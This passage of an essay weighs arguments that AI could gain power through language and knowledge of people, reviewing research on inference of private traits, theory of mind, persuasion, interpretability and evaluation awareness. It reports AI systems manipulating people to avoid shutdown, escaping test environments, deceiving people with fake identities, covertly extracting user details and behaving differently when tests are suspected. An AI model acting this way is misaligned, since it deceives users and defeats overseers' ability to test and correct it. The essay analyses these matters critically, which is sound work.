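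This argument differs from the one Harari made in 2023. A credit model needs no mastery of language to have power over a mortgage applicant, because the bank has let it make the decision. His main example of harm that has already happened involves no machine-written language either. In Myanmar in 2016 and 2017, Facebook's recommendation algorithm spread conspiracy theories about the Rohingya minority because outrage kept people watching. People made the videos, but Facebook had given the algorithm the job of choosing who saw them. According to Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, in which Harari describes the episode, Facebook's own researchers estimated that the algorithm auto-played 53 per cent of all videos watched in Myanmar, and that auto-play accounted for 70 per cent of the views of one hateful video. The percentages do not show how many viewers believed what they saw,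 or how much of the violence would have happened anyway.

Harari also became more specific about where a manipulative machine could succeed. A "super-Machiavellian" AI that learned to manipulate the American president would still face Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the press and large companies. In a dictatorship it would need to manipulate only one paranoid man. Harari thinks this would be easy, and points to the wives, eunuchs and generals who turned emperors into puppets, though many of them had lived near the emperor for years or commanded troops. Robinson's 2026 review, *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, adds that dictators have another reason to worry, because they keep human subordinates in line partly through fear and cannot send an AI to a prison camp.

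Harari concedes a lot with the point about democracies. In 2023 he had warned that AI's command of language could destroy democracy. He still thinks bots could ruin public conversation, but by his own account even a machine that could talk the president into anything would be far from governing the United States.

In January 2026 he returned to the subject of language in a speech at Davos, saying that AI would take over anything made of words, including law, books and religion (transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). He then asked the leaders in the audience whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons, able to own property, sue and run companies. Corporations already have this status, as do rivers in New Zealand and some Hindu gods, but until now humans have made the decisions for them. The question is a good one, but it fits poorly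 with the rest of the speech, because an AI that could take over the legal system through command of words alone would not need a government to recognise it.

At the same event he compared AI to the Anglo-Saxon mercenaries whom the British king Vortigern is supposed to have invited to fight his enemies, and who stayed and took the country. They did so with weapons, after the king had given them a place in his army, and language played very little part.

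### Hinton's argument from Machiavelli

Hinton, whose research underlies modern neural networks, left Google in May 2023 and began warning about them almost at once. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports a talk Hinton gave that week, in which he said that somebody will sooner or later let AI systems set their own subgoals. He argued that such a system will soon find that more control helps with nearly any goal. It will also have read every novel and everything Machiavelli wrote, so it will know how to manipulate people without their realising it. It can then get a person to pull a lever that it can't pull itself. Hogg's (2023) *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'* reports that Hinton said that October, on the American television programme *60 Minutes*, that AI would avoid being turned off by persuading people not to do it.

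Hinton's argument requires much less than Harari's, because the machine has to convince only the few people who can switch it off, rather than change anyone's religion or currency. The situation is the same as in Yudkowsky's AI-box games, except that the machine would have read more than the person who played the AI.

Reading about manipulation is a doubtful way to become good at it, however. In fiction, the author decides whether a trick works. Othello believes Iago because Shakespeare wrote him that way, so a model that learns from the play learns how a successful lie is depicted. Machiavelli's career also suggests that knowing about manipulation is not enough. He lost his post in Florence in 1512, and the new Medici rulers had him tortured. He dedicated *The Prince* to one of the Medici in the hope of getting a job, but did not get it. But language models also learn from human raters'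 reactions to their answers, a kind of practice that reading cannot provide.

Hinton's political example has a different problem. He said that anyone who can manipulate people can invade a building in Washington without going there, evidently referring to the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. The man who addressed that crowd was the sitting president, and he had built his following over years. The same speech from an unknown account would probably have sent no one to the Capitol. The attack also failed to stop Congress, which reconvened that night and certified the election.

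Hinton has repeated the argument since. In August 2025 he told the Ai4 conference that AI might manipulate people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets, according to Madata's *Ο «νονός» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης προτείνει «μητρικά ένστικτα» για την αποφυγή αφανισμού*, a Greek report. But the adult in this comparison also controls the sweets and is physically stronger than the child, so his power doesn't come from intelligence alone. A few weeks later TechRadar's *AI pioneer warns that machines are better at emotional manipulation* quoted Hinton as saying that models had learned all their manipulative skills just by predicting the next word, because people manipulate each other so much in writing. He also said that AI was already better than a person at manipulating someone when both could see the target's Facebook page. Experiments can test this claim much more easily than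 the comparison with toddlers.

All these versions rest on the belief that a much more intelligent party ends up in charge. mindrevolution, in *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, recounts that Hinton asked the journalist Alex Kantrowitz how many cases he knew of a much less intelligent thing controlling a much more intelligent one. Kantrowitz answered "Zero". Hinton himself offers one case, a baby controlling its mother, and for that reason he wants developers to give AI something like maternal instincts. Harari gives other cases in *Nexus*. The physicists who built bombs for the Soviet Union took their orders from Communist ideologues, and he says that Iranian and Israeli physicists take theirs from experts in theology. These cases show that the most intelligent people are often not the ones giving orders, but they do not refute Hinton, because he expects a far larger gap between people and machines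 than the one between a physicist and a minister.

By 2026 manipulation had become a smaller part of Hinton's case. *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026) reports that in August he was alarmed by models from OpenAI and Anthropic that had escaped from test environments and hacked into other systems. He said people would not keep control simply by outthinking such systems. Hacking into a computer doesn't require persuading anyone, but an AI can combine hacking with manipulation. That same week the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model had, unprompted, used fake identities to deceive real people while trying to plant malicious code. *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that in October he said humanity would be "toast" unless developers made AI care about people. He presumably doubts that we can rely on making people harder to manipulate.

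Some critics have objected less to Hinton's argument than to his priorities. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, complained in 2023 that he was skipping over harms already happening, such as discrimination and fake pornography, "to worry about something farther off" (TRT World's *Scientists warn of AI dangers but disagree on solutions*). She may be right about this even if Hinton's predictions are correct.

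### Landgrebe and Smith deny the mastery

Harari and Hinton both assume that a machine can master language. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith deny this in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which appeared in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. They argue that mastering language well enough to hold a conversation on any subject is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. On their view, if machines cannot master language, they cannot have general intelligence either.

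What a person says next in a conversation depends on who is speaking, what each speaker wants, where they are and everything they have said so far, and any remark may change the subject or purpose of the conversation. These remarks come from the human brain, which is a complex system in the physicist's sense. Its parts change as they interact, energy constantly flows through it, and its behaviour depends on its surroundings and history. Such a system is not ergodic, which means that watching it for a long time does not reveal fixed probabilities that will hold in future.

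Landgrebe and Smith see only two ways of getting such a system into a computer. Programmers could write equations for it, but nobody can write or solve the equations for a brain. An algorithm could instead learn from examples, but only if the examples are representative of what comes later, which no sample of a non-ergodic system is. They conclude that no computer can master conversation or have general intelligence. They also say machines will never have a will, and so can't set out to rule anyone.

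The argument fails in the step from the brain to conversation. A chatbot has to produce something that a competent speaker might say, and there are usually many acceptable answers. It does not have to compute what a particular woman will say at breakfast tomorrow, which may well be impossible. Harari points out in his interview with Spotmedia that aeroplanes have no feathers and still fly faster than birds. People also manage to talk, though they learn from past experience that does not fully represent the future.

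Landgrebe and Smith kept their conclusion in the second edition, which came out in 2025, when hundreds of millions of people were already talking to language models. They treat a language model as a statistical model of sequences of symbols that calculates a likely continuation without understanding it, meaning it or wanting anything from the reader.

The models of 2026 hold long conversations on almost any subject and follow the user when the subject changes, and judges in a 2025 Turing test identified one model as the human more often than they did the real people. The 2022 argument was wrong about what machines would be able to do with words. Landgrebe and Smith can still say that this is not mastery because mastery requires understanding, but that does not answer Harari or Hinton, whose arguments depend only on the effect on the listener. If a man sells his house because a chatbot gave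 him bad advice, he has lost the house whether or not the chatbot understood what a house is. And if Landgrebe and Smith accepted these conversations as mastery, their premise that mastery of language is sufficient for general intelligence would oblige them to grant it to machines, which their book argues is impossible.

Their denial that machines have a will has the same problem. The Anthropic model acted as if it had an aim when it deceived people with fake identities, and a philosophical argument that it had no will would not have protected them.

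The mathematics may be more useful against the claim that a machine could control a society. A society is also a complex system, and steering one for decades, unlike writing a good paragraph, would require the kind of foresight that Dubarle and Wiener doubted a governing machine could have.

### A perfect judgment that nobody issued

A critic can also grant that machines have mastered language and deny that this gives them power. The American philosopher John Searle and the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu worked out most of what such a critic needs, although both were writing about human speakers. (Searle was better known in AI for arguing that computers understand nothing, but the point here would hold even if they understood everything.)

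In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), Searle analysed institutional facts with the formula

*X* counts as *Y* in context *C*.

A printed piece of paper counts as a ten-pound note in the United Kingdom, and this status lets its holder do things that the paper's physical properties would not. Searle agrees with Harari that such facts exist only because people accept them, and that there could be none without language. In *Making the Social World* (2010), he wrote that people create these facts through declarations, which make something true by representing it as true, as when a registrar declares a couple married.

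A wedding guest who says the registrar's words, even with more feeling, does not marry the couple. The registrar's words work because the law allows her to conduct marriages. The law works because parliament passed it, and parliament can pass laws because people accept that it may. Each declaration depends on the speaker's status, which depends on an earlier declaration, until the chain ends in people's acceptance of who may declare what. Better wording does not help at any point in this chain.

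Bourdieu made a similar point in *Language and Symbolic Power* (1991), where he criticised philosophers who looked for the power of words in the words themselves. He thought it came from an institution that had delegated its authority to the speaker, and he illustrated this with the sceptre that speakers hold in Homer's assemblies. In his account, the right person has to say the words in the right setting and in the right form, and of these a language model can supply the form.

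A court judgment written by a language model would have no legal force, however good it was. Suppose a householder has fallen out with her builder over an unfinished roof and asks a model for a judgment. It writes exactly what the best judge in the country would have written, and orders the builder to pay her £40,000 within 28 days. The text does not change what he owes her. When she sends it to the bailiffs, they ask for a claim number, but the court has no record of a claim, and the bank will not freeze the builder's account.

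Then she sues him properly. A tired judge hears both sides and signs two clumsy pages ordering him to pay the same sum, and this time the bailiffs can take his van.

Something close to the first half of this story happened in New York in 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a claim against an airline. The plaintiff's lawyers cited several judgments that ChatGPT had invented, complete with case numbers and the names of real judges. The airline's lawyers could not find the judgments, and the court fined the plaintiff's lawyers and their firm $5,000. The invented opinions were also badly reasoned, but even if the reasoning had been excellent, the airline's lawyers would still not have found them in the law reports.

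A forged court document can work for a while. The builder might pay on seeing it, as victims of fraud often do, but the forgery depends on the court's authority and fails when somebody telephones the court. Bourdieu thought that an educated, official way of speaking impressed people partly because it took years of schooling to acquire and was therefore scarce. AI now lets anyone write that way for pennies. Some people will trust such prose more than they should, and others may stop treating it as a sign of anything and check the register instead.

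This objection weakens Harari's argument much more than Hinton's. The engineer beside the off switch already has the authority to leave the machine on, so it needs no authority of its own to persuade her.

### How a machine could come to have authority

Harari can reply that acceptance changes. People once accepted that kings could make law by themselves, and later most didn't. Acceptance in Searle's sense also doesn't require a ceremony, or even approval, because going along with an arrangement is often enough. So people might come to give authority to a machine simply because they found it useful.

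The judge in the roof case could begin by asking a model for first drafts. In the first year she might rewrite half of them, and by the fifth she might correct only the spelling of the parties' names. The model would then be deciding the cases, even though she still signed every judgment and nobody had passed a law or announced a change. It would have the kind of power that Harari's lawyer has within a legal system but not on the savannah. The builder might also put a clause in his next contract that lets a model settle disputes, because it is quicker than a court. If the law enforced such clauses, he would lose his van because of the thirty pages that were worthless before.

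Credit ratings show that this can happen. John Moody began grading American railway bonds in 1909. He held no public office, and investors read his grades because they found them helpful. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission wrote the ratings of recognised agencies into its rules on how much capital brokers must hold, which gave the agencies' opinions legal effect. The agencies gained this authority without eloquence, since their ratings were short codes such as "Aaa", but it took more than sixty years and a decision by a body that already had authority. Some of this authority could also be taken back. In 2010, after mortgage securities with top grades had collapsed in the financial crisis of 2008, Congress told regulators to remove ratings from their rules.

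An AI adviser might gain power faster than a human one, because it can advise on almost everything and millions of people can consult it at once. It might also be harder to remove once officials had forgotten how to do the work themselves. Harari raises this worry in the interview about *Nexus*, saying that nobody can simply switch off all the world's hospitals, schools and armies after discovering a mistake in the AI that runs them.

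Harari's conclusion therefore depends on his first premise's claim that people believe the stories, rather than on the premise that AI has mastered language. By 2026 AI has mastered language for practical purposes, and a machine can write the judgment. Institutions do consist partly of words, but the worthless judgment and a binding one can contain the same words. Harari tends to write as if people will believe a story if it is good enough. Searle and Bourdieu give reasons to think that belief also depends on who tells the story and what standing other people allow the teller. This makes Harari's oracle more plausible than his machine-written scriptures, because an adviser that is right about small things day after day can earn such standing. Fluent language helps mainly by making the adviser easy to ask. Finding out how far people then defer to it, particularly when it is wrong or when somebody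 they trust disagrees, requires observing them.

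## How well models know people and how well people know models

The knowledge claim compares how much AI systems can find out about people with how much people can find out about the systems. *AI Already Knows Us Too Well* (Nautilus, 2025), an essay by an AI ethicist, reports that GPT-4 worked out the ethicist's results on several standard personality tests from past chats. People's own judgement of how well a description fits them is weak evidence, because many also recognise themselves in horoscopes. Other researchers have compared models' guesses with people's own records and questionnaires.

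### Guessing private facts from text

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether nine language models could infer eight personal attributes, including age, sex, location and income, from the comments of 520 Reddit users. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5 per cent of the time, ranging from 62.5 per cent for income to 97.8 per cent for sex. In one of the paper's examples, a commuter complains about a nasty junction where traffic always holds them up before a "hook turn". GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers make some right turns from the left-hand lane.

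"Right" here means that GPT-4's answer matched the label the researchers had given the user after reading the same comments and looking things up. The experiment therefore can't show that GPT-4 could infer more than a careful reader. It did nearly the same job for about a hundredth of the cost, in far less time. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell only from 86 to about 55 per cent when a commercial tool first deleted place names, dates and similar details from the comments.

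In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages that openly stated traits like age or sex, had the open model Llama 3.3 guess such traits from the rest, and checked its guesses against what the volunteers said about themselves in a survey. On F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong guesses and missed cases, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket.

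Its mistakes followed stereotypes. The model treated technical questions as a sign that the user was a man and fluent English as a sign that the user was American. It classified half of the women as men, got the country wrong for about half of the Pakistani users, and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. It could easily profile a Pakistani woman who writes software as an American man. Newer models may do better, but the errors suggest that this model had mostly learned what kinds of people tend to write what, which is of little help with somebody unusual.

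An AI agent that can search the web may be able to find the person's name as well. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an agent a summary of each profile. The agent named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the others. Each profile cost $1 to $4. These users were not trying to hide, so most anonymous users would be harder to find. The researchers think a skilled investigator would have noticed the same clues but might have needed hours for each person. A stalker could always have done that work for one target, but doing it for a whole forum used to be too expensive.

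Much of the information a chatbot holds about its users comes from what they have told it. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 notes that ChatGPT had stored from the conversations of 80 volunteers. ChatGPT stored only 4 per cent of them after an explicit request to remember something. About half recorded something psychological, such as a fear of failure in big career decisions, and 84 per cent stayed close to what the user had said.

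An assistant with such notes can also reveal them. If it books a hotel for a diabetic user and asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies, whoever reads the message can guess that the user has diabetes, even though the assistant has not mentioned it. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented users. Another model read only the assistant's reply and made three guesses at the hidden attribute. Even with instructions to protect privacy, GPT-6.1 Sol revealed the attribute in 25.2 per cent of cases and two other leading models did so in about 16 per cent, after the researchers subtracted lucky guesses. They counted a case if any of five sampled replies revealed the attribute, so the rate for a single reply would be lower.

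### Reasoning about what other people believe

Misleading someone requires knowing what they already believe, which may differ from what is true. Psychologists test this ability, part of what they call theory of mind, with stories about false beliefs. In one story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. When asked where Sally will look for the marble, children younger than about four tend to say the box.

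Michal Kosinski, who had worked on the study of Facebook Likes, had an assistant write forty new stories of this kind so that models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), by James Strachan and colleagues, compared models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on tests of false beliefs, hints and misdirection. It did badly at spotting a faux pas, an unknowingly hurtful remark. Follow-up questions suggested that it usually made the right inference but was too cautious to commit to it.

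Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, objected that the models might only have learned what such stories look like. In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that she would expect chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, and the model still put the probability that she believed it held chocolate at 95 per cent. When he stipulated that Sam could not read, the figure was 98 per cent. He thought such failures should count for more than an average score. A machine that gets 3 × 7 and a hundred other easy products right but fails at 213 × 261 has probably memorised its answers, and an average score of 99 per cent would hide this.

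However, the failure may not be about beliefs. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the stories a little at a time and found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. A model could lack this common sense and still be good at working out what a customer believes about a pension.

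Models that reason step by step before answering are more robust. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested models such as GPT-5 and Claude on new stories that followed Ullman's pattern. The models solved most of these stories and nearly all of the classic tests, but almost every model still failed on two kinds of alteration. In one of these stories, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and while he is out Lin moves it onto a suitcase in the same room. Adu would see the flower as soon as he came back, but Claude called the story a classic false-belief task and answered that he would look on the chest.

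Questions in harder tests are about what one person thinks another person thinks, and so on. Many are easier than they look. For example, if Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watched each other watch somebody move a cake, the solver only needs to know where the cake is to say where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks it is. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 2.5 per cent of the four-level questions in one widely used test required the solver to keep four beliefs apart. The researchers wrote questions that did require this and asked four leading models for direct answers. Average accuracy fell from 73.5 per cent with one level to 20.0 per cent with four. The accuracy of GPT-6 Sol, the best of the four models, fell from 92.0 to 32.5 per cent.

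People did no better in a small pilot, getting about 9 per cent of the four- and five-level questions right, though they could not reread the stories. Few sales pitches or political speeches need four levels, and the models' weakness is also fairly easy to fix. When You and colleagues had GPT-6 Sol write down who had seen what and an ordinary program look up the answer, the two together got 76 per cent of the four-level questions right.

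A manipulator also has to predict how people's beliefs will affect what they do. In one story from the *SimpleToM* test set, a woman picks up a closed tube of crisps that have gone mouldy, and the model is asked whether she knows about the mould and whether she will pay for the crisps or complain. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found that a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered the question about knowledge correctly 99.4 per cent of the time but the question about behaviour only 28.9 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers. Reminding the model of its answer about knowledge raised the behaviour score to 63.2 per cent, which suggests that it often had the relevant knowledge and did not use it. The result is weak evidence about systems many times larger than this one, which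 has 8 billion parameters.

Larger models can use such reasoning in competitive games. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and 251 people play two games that reward guessing the opponent's next move. GPT-5 did about as well as people in the first, where an employee decides when to shirk and an employer decides when to inspect. It did better than people in the second, a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents who thought zero, one or two steps ahead. Every opponent was a computer program following a rule, though the human players believed they were facing a person. GPT-5 was therefore better at working out a rule, but human opponents, who can get bored or annoyed, may be harder to predict.

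### Predicting people in general

Models are good at predicting how groups of people respond. In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. It simulated how people with various backgrounds would answer with and without the experimental treatment, such as reading a particular message. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, and the correlation was no lower for experiments whose results nobody had published before GPT-4's training ended. A party choosing between two slogans could use such forecasts because, unlike personality profiles, they estimate how much difference a message makes.

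*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), by Marcel Binz and colleagues, describes Centaur, a version of Llama trained further on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from a description of the experiment and what the participant has done so far. For participants it had not been trained on, it typically gave the choice the person actually made a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with about 57 per cent for the models psychologists had designed for the individual experiments. Centaur also predicted choices better than those models when the researchers changed the story around a task, for example from spaceships to flying carpets.

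The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and others doubted that Centaur works like a human mind. Bowers found that it could recall 256 digits in a row, while people usually manage about seven. This matters more to psychologists, who want to know how people think, than to an advertiser who only wants correct predictions. But a model that fits people's choices without sharing their limits may predict badly in situations unlike those it trained on, and most conversations are unlike the psychology experiments Centaur trained on.

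### Predicting one person

A model can predict people well on average without being able to tell one person from another. If nine people in ten like a song, a model that guesses that everyone likes it will be right 90 per cent of the time, but it can't identify the people who don't.

Joon Sung Park and colleagues made a serious attempt at individuals in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The researchers then gave a language model the transcript and asked it to answer a long social survey as that person would. People do not answer such surveys the same way twice, so the researchers also had everyone repeat the survey two weeks later and divided the model's accuracy by the person's own consistency:

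68.85% ÷ 81.25% ≈ 0.85.

The model got about 69 per cent of the answers right, although newspapers often reported the result as 85 per cent accuracy. A model given only the person's age, sex, race and political views scored 0.71 on the measure where the interview-based model scored 0.85, so the two-hour interview added 0.14. In economic games, where people decided how to share or risk money, the interview gave no clear advantage.

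Later tests went further from the material the model had been given. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of Americans who had each answered about 500 questions, and compared people and twins in 19 new studies (*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, 2025). The twins' answers were about 75 per cent accurate, no better than those of a model given only basic demographic facts. The correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was about 0.2. By the formula used earlier for Facebook Likes, a twin would put two strangers in the right order on a question about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 by guessing. The correlation was still higher than with demographics alone, so the detailed answers had given the twins some information about individuals. The twins predicted answers about politics less well than answers about personality and social behaviour.

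*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) found something similar after a month of casual conversation. Twenty people chatted with a bot called Day, and a model then filled in a questionnaire about each person's values. On a six-point scale, its answers matched the person's own exactly 30.1 per cent of the time and came within one point 63.6 per cent of the time. If people's answers were spread evenly over the scale, uniformly random answers would average about 17 and 44 per cent. The model inferred that one participant cared little about wealth partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab. When shown two unlabelled charts of their values, 75 per cent of the participants preferred the one based on their own answers.

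The other 25 per cent preferred the model's chart. Some had misread the questionnaire, so the chart may have described them more accurately than their own answers did. One man, however, had said that his country's security mattered to him, and the model had scored him low on it because the subject never came up. After reading the model's explanation, he began to agree with it. He may have learned something about himself, or a fluent account of his values may have changed what he said about them. If the account changed his answer, then asking people whether an AI understands them partly measures how persuasive it is.

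A scammer who sends a million messages can make money using only knowledge of people in general. But someone trying to get a particular engineer to leave a machine switched on needs to know that engineer, and the evidence that models understand individuals is much weaker than the evidence that they understand people in general.

### Telling a model from a person

People often cannot tell that they are talking to a machine. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version of the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Each judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 per cent of the time when it was told to play a rather shy young person who knew internet slang, and 36 per cent of the time without those instructions. They chose ELIZA, which the researchers included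 for comparison, 23 per cent of the time.

Five minutes is short, and a judge who knew what to ask might have done better. But ordinary users don't usually interrogate strangers online, and newer models write more naturally than GPT-4.5 did. They can also keep posing as human when challenged. Day, the bot in the study of values, told one participant that it lived in the rainy Pacific Northwest. When another accused it of being an AI, it treated the accusation as a joke and said it was just Day.

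Labelling chatbots would solve part of this problem, since people could take into account that they were talking to one. But users still would not know what the operator had instructed the chatbot to do, because those instructions usually stay hidden. Staab and colleagues set up a chatbot to be pleasant company while secretly trying to learn the user's home town, age and sex. For ethical reasons they tested it only on simulated users, played by GPT-4 with instructions to keep those facts private. The chatbot still worked out 59 per cent of them while appearing to make friendly conversation about subjects such as the weather.

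### Looking inside a model

Developers can learn about a language model by inspecting it as well as by talking to it. The model consists of billions of numbers, and its developers can read every one of them. Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers do and to explain the model's behaviour from its internal workings.

A model is built from neurons, each of which produces a number that varies with the input. Most researchers believed that a typical neuron mixes several unrelated concepts, such as legal language and the colour green, and they trained additional networks to separate them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that these additional networks are mostly unnecessary, estimating that about 90 per cent of the neurons in one open model have a single main function if one treats their positive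 and negative values separately. Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* (November 2026) that a neuron seldom contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

If they are right, researchers can label the parts of a model more easily than most expected. But labels alone don't explain why a model gave a particular answer, just as a list of what every employee of a bank does wouldn't tell a customer why the bank refused her a loan. To explain one answer, researchers have to follow the effects of many neurons through dozens of layers. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku reached particular answers, and reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025).

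Their work also gives a reason not to ask the model instead. To add 36 and 59, Claude used one pathway to estimate the sum and another to find its last digit. But when they asked how it had done the sum, Claude described carrying the one. It had apparently learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but learned to add in some other way. The reasoning that newer models write out before answering is more useful, though de Haan and colleagues note that it does not always include what influenced the answer. They also saw only summaries of GPT-5's and Claude's reasoning.

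Researchers can learn more about a model when they look for something specific. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Wentao Zhu and colleagues gave two small models stories about false beliefs and trained simple statistical tools on the models' internal activity. The tools could identify separately what the character believed and what was true. When the researchers pushed the activity in the directions they had found, the models did better or worse at belief tests, including kinds of test that the tools had not trained on. No psychologist has this kind of access to a patient. But the researchers knew which belief they were looking for, and it is harder to find an aim that nobody has thought to look for.

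### Models that recognise a test

Developers and governments cannot yet use interpretability to predict what a model will do in general, so they still learn most about it by putting it in test situations and watching. This works less well if the model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported that in 96 per cent of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its makers intend.

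A model that recognises a test may behave just as it would elsewhere, like a driver who drives as usual after noticing the examiner. But the examiner can't tell, so good behaviour in the test could mean that the model behaves well in general, or only that it behaves well when it recognises a test.

The 96 per cent also needs to be compared with how often the model suspects a test in ordinary conversations. If the two rates were the same, its suspicion would not help it tell tests from real use. If the rate is much higher in tests, the model can often tell when people are studying it, which is an important thing to know about them.

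### The developers' advantage

So far the comparison has favoured the machines, but developers can test a model in ways that nobody can test a person. They can copy it, ask every copy the same question, then change one word and ask again. Ullman's experiments depended on this. He could compare GPT-3.5's answers about a cat *in* a box and a cat *on* a box without the first question affecting the second answer. He also found that an accidental double space in one story changed the answer.

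Developers can also alter a model. Saxena and colleagues adjusted a small set of added weights before each group of questions and restored them afterwards, so every group began with the same model. Unlike a salesman with a customer, a developer can try ten thousand prompts on the same model, clear its memory after each one, and edit the model if none of them works.

The model usually has little more than one conversation to go on, and it can't go back and try a different opening. If it puts a user off, she may leave for good. It also has trouble checking what she says. In the study of values, for example, participants showed the bot only part of themselves, and one compared herself to the moon because the bot had seen only one side of her.

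This is a strong reply to the knowledge claim, but it has limits. Developers can replay any conversation, but they can't try every conversation that hundreds of millions of users might have. Evaluation awareness also makes replays less reliable, because a test that the model can detect no longer reproduces the real situation. And although a model is limited to one conversation while it is talking, the company that runs it can store millions of conversations, find out which replies kept people talking, and use those replies to train the next version. A persuader that can compare the results of millions of attempts has some of the advantage over its listeners that developers have over models, although the listeners are different people and remember earlier conversations.

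### Who knows more than whom

The asymmetry holds for ordinary users. A regular user may have told a chatbot about her work and health worries for a year without knowing what instructions it has or how it arrives at its answers. She can reduce the gap a little, because ChatGPT lets users read and delete the notes it stores, and European law gives them a right to a copy of their data, which is how Dash and colleagues obtained theirs. Neither shows her what the model might infer from her next message. Still, the company holds this knowledge about her as much as the model does, as in Zuboff's account of epistemic inequality. The model's own picture of her may be rather conventional, particularly if she is older or comes from a country that the model is less accurate about.

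Developers have far more information about a model's construction and record than the model is likely to have about any of them, and they can stop it, retrain it or examine its internal workings. But they cannot reliably predict what it will do in a situation they have not tried, or be sure that its behaviour in tests is typical. The people who could switch off the machine in Hinton's scenario are also the ones best placed to study it, so the claim that AI would know people better than they know it is weakest where a little persuasion would do the most damage. The developers' advantage would shrink if the model had years of their emails, or if they let it do most of the research on its successors.

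Society has less access than the developers do. Nautilus complains that companies, with few exceptions, do not give outside researchers data on how chatbots affect their users. Outsiders who want to know whether such systems change people's minds have mostly had to recruit people and run their own experiments. Researchers studying ChatGPT's memory had to find 80 volunteers, and the largest collection of histories described here came from about a thousand of the hundreds of millions of users. A company can compare the effects of two versions of a chatbot on a whole country and keep the result to itself. Governments can require access, as they do with banks, without first solving interpretability.

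## The first persuasion experiments with language models, 2023 to 2025

If a persuader's power comes from knowing its listener, as in the asymmetry argument, it should do better with facts about that listener than without them. Experimenters can easily test this by giving a model profiles of some participants but not others. Comparing a model with a human persuader does not test it, because the model may win by writing faster or knowing more about the subject. Researchers made both comparisons between 2023 and 2025.

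### Why persuasive selections of facts are hard to find

A theoretical result from the same period helps to explain what a persuader needs to know. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, considers a persuader who never lies and only chooses which facts to mention. The listener revises a belief by the rules of probability after hearing them. The persuader's problem is whether any selection of facts *R* raises the listener's belief in a claim *E* to some threshold *p*:

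P(*E* given *R*) ≥ *p*.

Suppose Ruth is considering a second-hand van and can imagine 13 equally likely stories about it. In six the van is sound, and in each of the other seven a different part is faulty: the engine, gearbox, clutch, brakes, steering, suspension or bodywork. Her belief that the van is sound is 6/13, or 46 per cent, and she will buy it if that reaches 80 per cent. The seller has five genuine repair invoices. Each invoice rules out faults in the parts it covers, but it also rules out a different one of the six sound stories, because it shows that the van has given trouble.

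| What the seller shows | Sound stories left | Faulty stories left | Ruth's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 7 | 46% |
| A: gearbox, clutch, brakes, steering | 5 | 3 | 63% |
| B: engine, gearbox, clutch | 5 | 4 | 56% |
| C: brakes, steering, suspension | 5 | 4 | 56% |
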